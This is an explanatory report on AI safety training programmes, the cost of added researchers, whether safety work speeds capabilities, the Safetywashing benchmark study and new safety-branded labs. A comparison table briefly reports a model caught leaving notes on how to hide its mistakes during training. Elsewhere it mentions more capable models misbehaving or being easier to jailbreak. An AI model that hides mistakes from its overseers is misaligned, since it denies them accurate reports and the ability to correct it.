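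Policy work has its own fellowships, and MATS also takes people with government experience, especially in national security, cybersecurity or US-China relations. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 3.8% of applicants who chose the policy and strategy track, compared with 6.4% of those who chose the experimental research track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some people appear in both figures.

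People who are good at running events, managing projects or hiring can enter through operations. Kairos and the research centre Constellation started the Generator Residency for such generalists in 2026. Kairos also advertised generalist jobs paying $105,000 to $145,000 a year, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Where do alumni work?

MATS reports that 80% of the people who finished its program before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 work at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute, Redwood and METR. About 10% have co-founded a safety or security start-up, such as Apollo Research or Timaeus. Coefficient Giving's chief executive repeated the 80% figure in his annual letter, where he also disclosed that his wife works at MATS.

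Some former safety fellows who join AI companies work outside safety. In 2024 MATS listed one former fellow on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the models, and another who worked on both alignment and pretraining there. By a rough estimate, around 30 of about 650 current and former fellows from nine fellowships worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. People in the field disagree about whether such jobs help or harm safety.

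Fellows also publish a lot. In the study of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences, MATS was the main organisation behind 48 safety papers, more than any other. Mila had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. The counting rules favoured MATS, because a fellowship could get credit for a paper that mentioned it only in the acknowledgments, while a company got credit only if its staff led the work. Google DeepMind's staff contributed to 107 of the papers. Still, 48 papers is a good record for a programme that started with five fellows.

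BlueDot Impact's results are harder to interpret. It says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. At that rate, about 2,500 of its 10,000 alumni would have got such jobs, but 80,000 Hours puts the number in full-time AI safety jobs at nearly 1,000. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity and probably counts a wider range of jobs as impactful. The 25% may also describe only recent students.

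### Did the programmes cause these careers?

Job figures can overstate how much a course helps people get hired. At the end of ARENA's 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had confirmed their offers before the course began. The course can't have got them hired, though it may have made them better at those jobs. Two other participants were being considered for jobs as a direct result of being on the course, which is better evidence that it had an effect.

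MATS's job figures may also overstate the programme's effect, because it selects strong applicants. References from people at AI safety organisations especially helped applicants, and reviewers also looked at publication records. Someone who has published good research and already knows people in the field has a reasonable chance of finding a safety job without MATS. Selecting such people would improve a programme's job figures even if it taught them nothing.

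In a 2025 survey of former MATS fellows with 123 replies, 32 people credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A better CV or reference can help one applicant beat another without increasing the number of people doing safety research. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The survey's figures for where people work are inconsistent, so they can't be used to check the 80% figure.

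Kairos may have had more influence on a smaller share of its participants. It has identified about 80 former participants in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, a small share of the total given that a single SPAR round had 309 people. But SPAR takes people earlier in their careers, who are less likely to have got these jobs without help. Kairos says many of the 80 had taken part only in its own programmes, and thinks it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of these careers. This is some evidence of its influence, but some of them might have joined another programme if SPAR had turned them down.

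The best test would compare people who just got in with people who just missed out. MATS could follow the 63 applicants on its summer 2026 waiting list, whom mentors had thought good enough to rank. If 75% of them were working on safety two years later, compared with 80% of the fellows, the fellowship would have made little difference to who entered the field. The waitlisted applicants would be somewhat weaker on average, so the comparison would still overstate the fellowship's effect a little, but far less than the raw 80% does.

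Outside evaluators could do this for several programmes at once. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* evaluated another training programme for its organisers. In the discussion that followed, the evaluators' firm, Arb Research, saw an advantage in assessing similar programmes together, because the results would be comparable.

### What does an additional researcher cost?

Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people at $80,000 each, or $8 million in total, and 80 of them go on to work in safety research. If 50 of those 80 would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship has added only 30 researchers, at a cost of about $267,000 each. Dividing the total by all 80 gives $100,000, which understates the cost of each added researcher.

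| Would have found safety jobs anyway | Additional researchers | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $100,000 |
| 20 | 60 | $133,000 |
| 50 | 30 | $267,000 |
| 70 | 10 | $800,000 |

The programme could advertise the same 80% success rate in every row, while the real cost varies eightfold.

Competition for jobs could raise the cost further. If half of the 30 additional researchers took posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the field gained only 15 people, at $533,000 each. This matters less when employers can't fill their vacancies or when the new researchers bring their own funding.

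Helping people start sooner has value too. Suppose the 30 additional researchers each stay for four years, adding 120 years of work, and the fellowship gets the other 50 into the field six months earlier, adding another 25. If we ignore competition for jobs, that makes 145 extra years of research at about $55,000 a year, which would be good value if the research is useful. Even at $267,000, an additional researcher costs less than a year of a well-paid organiser's time, since senior staff at Kairos can earn up to $270,000 a year in the Bay Area.

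Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend over two years. To match the example's $267,000 per person, it would have to add about 190 people to the field, more than twice the number of former participants it has found in safety jobs so far. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the money will go towards starting new organisations.

### Where do people get stuck?

Good mentors are scarce. MATS has roughly 100 of them for about 120 fellows, and each mentor also has another job. SPAR asks its mentors for only two to ten hours a week, which makes better use of their time but gives newcomers less help. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, which should let SPAR grow without relying entirely on famous researchers.

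Junior jobs may be an even tighter limit. McAleese counted about 600 technical researchers, a number growing by 21 to 26% a year, which implies roughly 130 to 160 new posts a year at organisations that specialise in safety. MATS now runs three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). If each has about 120 fellows, MATS alone will train about 360 people a year. Some will start organisations, replace people who leave, or join companies and universities that McAleese undercounted, and the recent rise in funding should create more jobs. But the number of new posts would have to rise a great deal to absorb everyone from MATS, SPAR and the other programmes.

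Of 647 current and former fellows at nine programmes, 11% had gone on to a second fellowship. The figure was 7% at MATS and 20% at ERA, another fellowship. These fellows may have been unable to find jobs, or changing careers may take more than three months, in which case a second fellowship may be worth the money.

Nonprofits also lose people over pay. A MATS stipend works out to about $77,000 a year. Independent organisations pay experienced staff much more, and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds offers engineers $250,000 to $350,000. But safety staff at the big AI companies can earn millions. The gap is widest for experienced people, whom nonprofits need to train and manage everyone else.

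### Does the field train too many researchers and too few managers?

In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, including people who can manage projects and start organisations. It said the field couldn't make good use of its new funding without them.

Other organizations are also trying to bring in more founders. MATS added a track for founders and people who want to build up the field. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders through Project Tailwind. BlueDot's Incubator Week invites potential founders to San Francisco for five days and offers up to $200,000 to those whose plans it wants to back. Funders probably wouldn't search this hard if they already had plenty of founders.

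Kairos has a stake in the question, since it trains generalists and was hiring several. It also hasn't shown that there are too many researchers, and METR and Coefficient Giving have both described a shortage of people for technical safety work.

Thousands of people want a first position in safety research, but few can lead a research team, and a 12-week course won't teach a newcomer to do it. The field therefore seems short of managers and founders, and although it has too many applicants for junior positions, it doesn't have too many good researchers. Moving promising researchers into management could make things worse if they would otherwise have become mentors.

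Data on vacancies would help settle the argument. If operations jobs stayed open for six months while research jobs attracted dozens of well-qualified candidates, Kairos would have a strong case. Application numbers alone aren't enough evidence, because many applicants aren't ready for the work.

### The expansion of 2026

Interest in the field grew quickly in 2026. SPAR received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos says many applicants cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the Hugging Face hack as the reason they became interested. More of the applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also increased.

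Kairos grew from three staff in January to 12 by the time it announced its $50 million grant, and it wants 18 by the end of the year. It now supports more than 100 organisers of university groups each semester, up from 15 at the start. It also planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. In early 2027 it will open Kairos Labs to help people start new projects, especially non-technical ones.

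BlueDot is growing just as fast, from six staff to 20 in six months. It expects to have around 50 within a year and is building a campus for more than 200 people in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week fellowship there from February 2027, with flights, housing and food included.

One reason for Kairos's enthusiasm is that newcomers seem to become useful sooner. It used to think that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only about the top tenth of SPAR's participants. Someone outside that group who drops out because of it could end up without a degree or a safety job.

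The expansion also makes the field more dependent on Coefficient Giving, which funds Kairos, BlueDot and ARENA and gave MATS early support. Coefficient already pays for much of the research outside companies, and it now pays for much of the training that determines who will do it. If its staff misjudge what makes a good researcher, several programmes could make the same mistake.

Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database that lets training programmes and employers share information about participants and job applicants. It should help good people get noticed, and candidates can see their own profiles or opt out. But mentors' ratings are subjective. At MATS, mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on everything. One mentor's poor opinion of a fellow could reach every employer that uses the database.

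### Is AI reducing the demand for junior researchers?

AI agents can now do many of the tasks that research teams used to give to beginners, such as writing code and running experiments. An experienced researcher with good agents might therefore need fewer assistants. None of the training programmes has published figures on whether employers are hiring fewer junior people as a result.

The training programmes are growing, and Kairos says it is more eager than before to support people early in their careers. But this is weak evidence that jobs are available, because philanthropists pay for most of the training places and can add more even if employers aren't hiring.

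MATS's budgets suggest that fellows' work is changing. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute. For winter 2027, the stipend has risen by 28%, and the maximum compute budget for technical fellows has quadrupled to about $48,000. Fellows could use the extra compute to direct AI agents or to run larger experiments themselves. Beginners who direct agents would need to be good at choosing questions and checking the agents' results, skills that researchers used to learn by doing the routine work.

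## Does safety research also speed up AI capabilities?

Some safety research does speed up capabilities. Learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research and helped turn language models into products people wanted to use. People who worried about AI's dangers went on to build GPT-3 and found Anthropic, and a donor with the same worries gave OpenAI $30 million while it was still a nonprofit. It's much harder to say how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. An inventor of the human-feedback method estimates that it made a difference of a few weeks at most, but his critics think the effect was larger. Nobody has a good estimate of how much difference founding Anthropic made.

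### Learning from human feedback

Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Paul Christiano talked to thought that training AI on people's judgements would cost too much to be practical. He worked on the method at OpenAI partly to prove them wrong, so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising work that people can't easily check. The paper that introduced the method, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), estimated that 5,000 judgements took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

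OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reviewers preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the new model was as big as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time. That share fell to 71% when GPT-3 got a few examples to imitate, so part of the gain probably came from drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had.

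ChatGPT came out that November, and people have argued ever since about how much human feedback contributed to its success. Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that training it to imitate well-written conversations would have had much the same effect. A reader replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

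Christiano and the reader disagreed less than it seemed. The reader guessed that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would add only 2 to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that, and thought the extra money might bring very advanced AI forward by a week or two. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. But the reader thought the extra money would do several times more harm than ordinary AI spending, because much of it would go directly to very advanced AI. There was also a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than either of them expected.

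Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to offer a test of how much training with human feedback is worth commercially. Readers guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without it, and the chatbot behaved so badly that Christiano's critic called it "economically unviable". If they were right, human feedback was worth a lot. But the difference seemed modest in a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022, only one of which was trained with human feedback.

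Defenders also say that later safety work needed the method. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) counts it as safety research because it enabled methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback based on written principles. Christiano adds that holding the method back would only have hidden what models could do, and that progress would have been more sudden once companies found out.

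Christiano also argues that someone would have developed training with human feedback anyway, which makes the harm from developing it smaller. A reader pointed out that the same reasoning makes the benefit smaller too. Christiano answers that doing things sooner matters, which is true, but that applies to the harm as well.

Newer safety methods will probably speed up capabilities too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that alignment difficulties may hold back capabilities, since a company can't make good use of systems it can't control to automate its research. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are an example. Better safeguards let the company restart its largest training run, so the people who built them sped up its capabilities work as well as making it safer.

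### People who came for safety and built models

Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Three years later, several of Anthropic's future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model will improve as it gets larger and is trained on more data. Anthropic says the same team led the work on GPT-3. This work probably advanced capabilities more than anything in the human-feedback papers.

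Safety researchers who advanced AI capabilities might have done so without the safety movement, since people this good at machine learning would have had plenty of offers from AI companies anyway. Christiano guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not in the top ten, and that he brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Some alumni of the training programmes now take capability jobs too, but nobody has checked how many would have done so without the training.

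### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered $10 million a year for three years in general support, although most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says the partnership mattered more than the money. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk, and it wanted a say in what OpenAI did. The prediction was a good one. The page also discloses that Open Philanthropy was judging an organisation where two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, were researchers, and that both lived in the same house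 as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) questioned the price of the seat. One possible explanation was that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could take that much, but Hoffman pointed out that this contradicted the published reasons for the grant.

Whether Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI sped up AI depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. In this hypothetical example, each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, and the grant's effect depends heavily on how much other money OpenAI could get.

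| OpenAI's other money | Chance of a breakthrough without the grant | Chance with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

OpenAI's original backers had talked of donating up to $1 billion. If they would really have paid, the last row may be closest to the truth. Another commenter, who had looked through messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, was certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, and thought it would probably have raised more money and created its for-profit company before 2019. In that case, the grant may even have slightly delayed OpenAI's shift to a commercial business.

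The benefits are just as uncertain. Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but the discussion includes no example of a decision he changed. The grant probably did little to speed up OpenAI's research, but it gave the company the approval of the field's biggest safety funder, which may have helped it recruit people who cared about safety.

### Should a company that fears AI build it?

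Anthropic argues that safety researchers need frontier models because the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also don't work on small models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need them to prove it.

A careful company at the frontier might also improve its competitors' safety practices. It can show that a safety method works in a real product, which makes the method easier to copy. Governments are also more likely to listen to a company that would have to follow its own proposals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a plan to advocate policies for the whole industry.

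Anthropic acknowledges that this strategy could speed up the spread of dangerous technology, and at first it showed some restraint. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and Anthropic released Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Anthropic also said that it generally didn't publish capabilities research.

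Critics doubt that this restraint can last. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objects that the company's founders, funders and staff all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that the company, in making the case for itself, neither discusses these incentives nor explains why other companies would pay attention to its safety work.

Even Anthropic's safety staff have a reason to want faster progress. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside the company, warns that their work depends largely on access to frontier technology, which Anthropic could lose if it ran short of compute or botched a major training run. This is probably true, but by the same reasoning almost anything that helps Anthropic compete can count as helping safety.

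An extra competitor can also leave less time for safety research. Suppose researchers would normally have a year to study each generation of models before a better one replaced it. If competition doubled the speed of development, they would have six months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the field would then make less safety progress before AI reached any given level of capability. Companies in a close race also have more reason to move staff and AI agents from safety to capabilities. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly warned about competition between developers.

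These arguments assume that Anthropic sped up the race. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, OpenAI might have moved just as quickly with fewer people pressing it to be careful. But Anthropic raised billions of dollars that might not have gone to OpenAI, and its reputation for safety attracted people who might otherwise have worked independently or stayed out of the industry.

### What evidence would settle the argument?

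The most useful evidence would be records from rival companies. Defenders would have a strong case if OpenAI's leaders had written that they were adopting a safeguard because Anthropic had, and critics would have one if they had written that they were cutting a test short because Anthropic was about to release a model. None of the companies has published records like these, so the public evidence is less direct.

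| Question | Evidence for the defenders | Evidence for the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Do rivals copy a careful company? | OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access in the same month as Anthropic | OpenAI then gave its evaluators much less access |
| Does a careful company hold back? | Anthropic kept Claude for research in 2022 | Its compute spending has since grown about fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI |
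| Do its commitments last? | It has promised outside audits of its safety framework | It weakened its pledge to pause, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also did |
| Does safety research need frontier models? | OpenAI found a model leaving notes on how to hide mistakes while still training it | People with no known link to a safety organisation write most of the safety papers at the leading conferences |

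The evidence that Anthropic has become a strong competitor is better than the evidence that it has changed how its rivals behave. This favours the critics only slightly, because nobody can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic.

Surveying Anthropic's safety staff about the other offers they had when they joined could help show where they would otherwise have worked. If most would have gone to nonprofits, the company has drawn people away from independent research, but if most would have worked on capabilities at Google or OpenAI, it has moved people from capabilities into safety.

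### The Safetywashing study

Researchers have also tried to measure how closely safety and capability are related. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, July 2024) examined whether safety tests were measuring general ability. If so, a company could train a bigger model, score better and advertise the result as safety progress.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in areas like mathematics and reading. They combined each model's scores into one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination captured 71% of the variation in the scores. They then compared the models' ranking by this number with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

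The comparison used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models finish in the same order on both tests except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
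|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (a test used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
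| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark with a 0.8 correlation to capability was hardly a separate test. Some safety benchmarks had negative correlations, which suggests that some dangers get worse as models improve.

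Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. They also thought people often call research "safety" because a safety team did it, because the company wants good publicity or because the label helps with grant applications. Funders who rely on the label could therefore end up paying for capability research.

The study shows that more capable models often score better on safety tests, not that safety research speeds up capabilities. It left out interpretability, which was later the largest topic at the conferences, because the area had no well-established benchmarks.

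A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary, raised the further objection that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations didn't prove causation and might not hold for later models, but thought they were a practical place to start.

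Later work gives more reason for caution about the exact numbers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied safety tests for AI agents and found that two measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. Even with 18 models, leaving out one developer's models could change the correlation to anywhere from −0.22 to 0.39. The 2024 study used 26 models, so its small correlations may also be unreliable, though its largest ones are less likely to be flukes.

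In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They too found that scores on some safety tests, including tests of ethics and bias, correlated more closely with capability than with each other. But a test's format often affected these correlations more than its subject did. Scores on benchmarks that used an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to correlate with each other, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Some of the correlations in the 2024 study may therefore come from the tests' format and grading.

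There is better support for the idea that some dangers grow with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found several on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, though it describes this evidence as preliminary.

### New labs that promise safety

Investors now put far more money into new AI labs than philanthropists give to AI safety. The Economist counted 29 "neolabs" founded over two years, which it defined as companies that put long-term research ahead of products (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had anything to sell. The philanthropists in Manifund's table gave or expected to give about $2.4 billion in 2025 and 2026 combined, roughly a tenth as much.

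Many neolabs have no particular connection to safety, and they spend heavily on chips, so safety companies don't necessarily have ten times as much money as safety charities. The total also depends on the definition of a neolab. The investment firm Leonis Capital counted 119 neolabs with $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

The best-known lab with a safety mission is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It has reportedly raised $8 billion ($5 billion of it from Nvidia), more than three times the philanthropists' two-year total. It plans to increase its compute tenfold within a year but has said little about its research, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного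 директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

Safe Superintelligence says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. One advantage is that it has no product to sell yet, so it is under less pressure than OpenAI to rush a launch. But outsiders can't tell whether its safety work is ahead of its capabilities work, and investors who have put in billions will presumably want a return.

The new labs also compete for researchers. In January 2026, Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reported that the labs were drawing promising students out of universities. Ben Spector, for example, took leave from a Stanford PhD to run Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million to find new ways of training models. A safety professor or a small nonprofit has little chance of matching what these labs can offer.

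### A company job or an independent one?

A safety researcher's best reasons to join a frontier company are access to its unreleased models and the chance to get fixes into its products. A researcher there may also be able to help stop a bad release, as OpenAI's safety staff did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The best reason to work independently is that the job might otherwise stay empty. METR struggles to hire enough researchers, while a frontier company that pays millions can usually find someone else. Suppose the company's second choice would be 90% as good, and the nonprofit would leave its post empty for a year. The researcher would then add a tenth of a year's work by joining the company and a whole year's by joining the nonprofit. Better access and more compute at the company would have to make the researcher ten times as productive to make up the difference. The gap disappears if the company's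 second choice would take the nonprofit job instead, but many people who want a company salary won't.

Independent researchers can also criticise companies without risking their jobs or their shares, and their work does less to help any one company compete. But they may depend on a single donor, and a company can still use whatever they publish.

The safety case for taking a capability job at a safety-minded company is much weaker. It depends on the company behaving better than its rivals once it is ahead, and on this mattering more than the extra speed of AI progress. This is the part of Anthropic's argument with the least evidence.

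An independent job usually looks better for work that researchers can do on open models, including much of interpretability. A company job makes more sense for work that needs unreleased models, especially if the company will put in writing what its researchers may publish and whom they may talk to.
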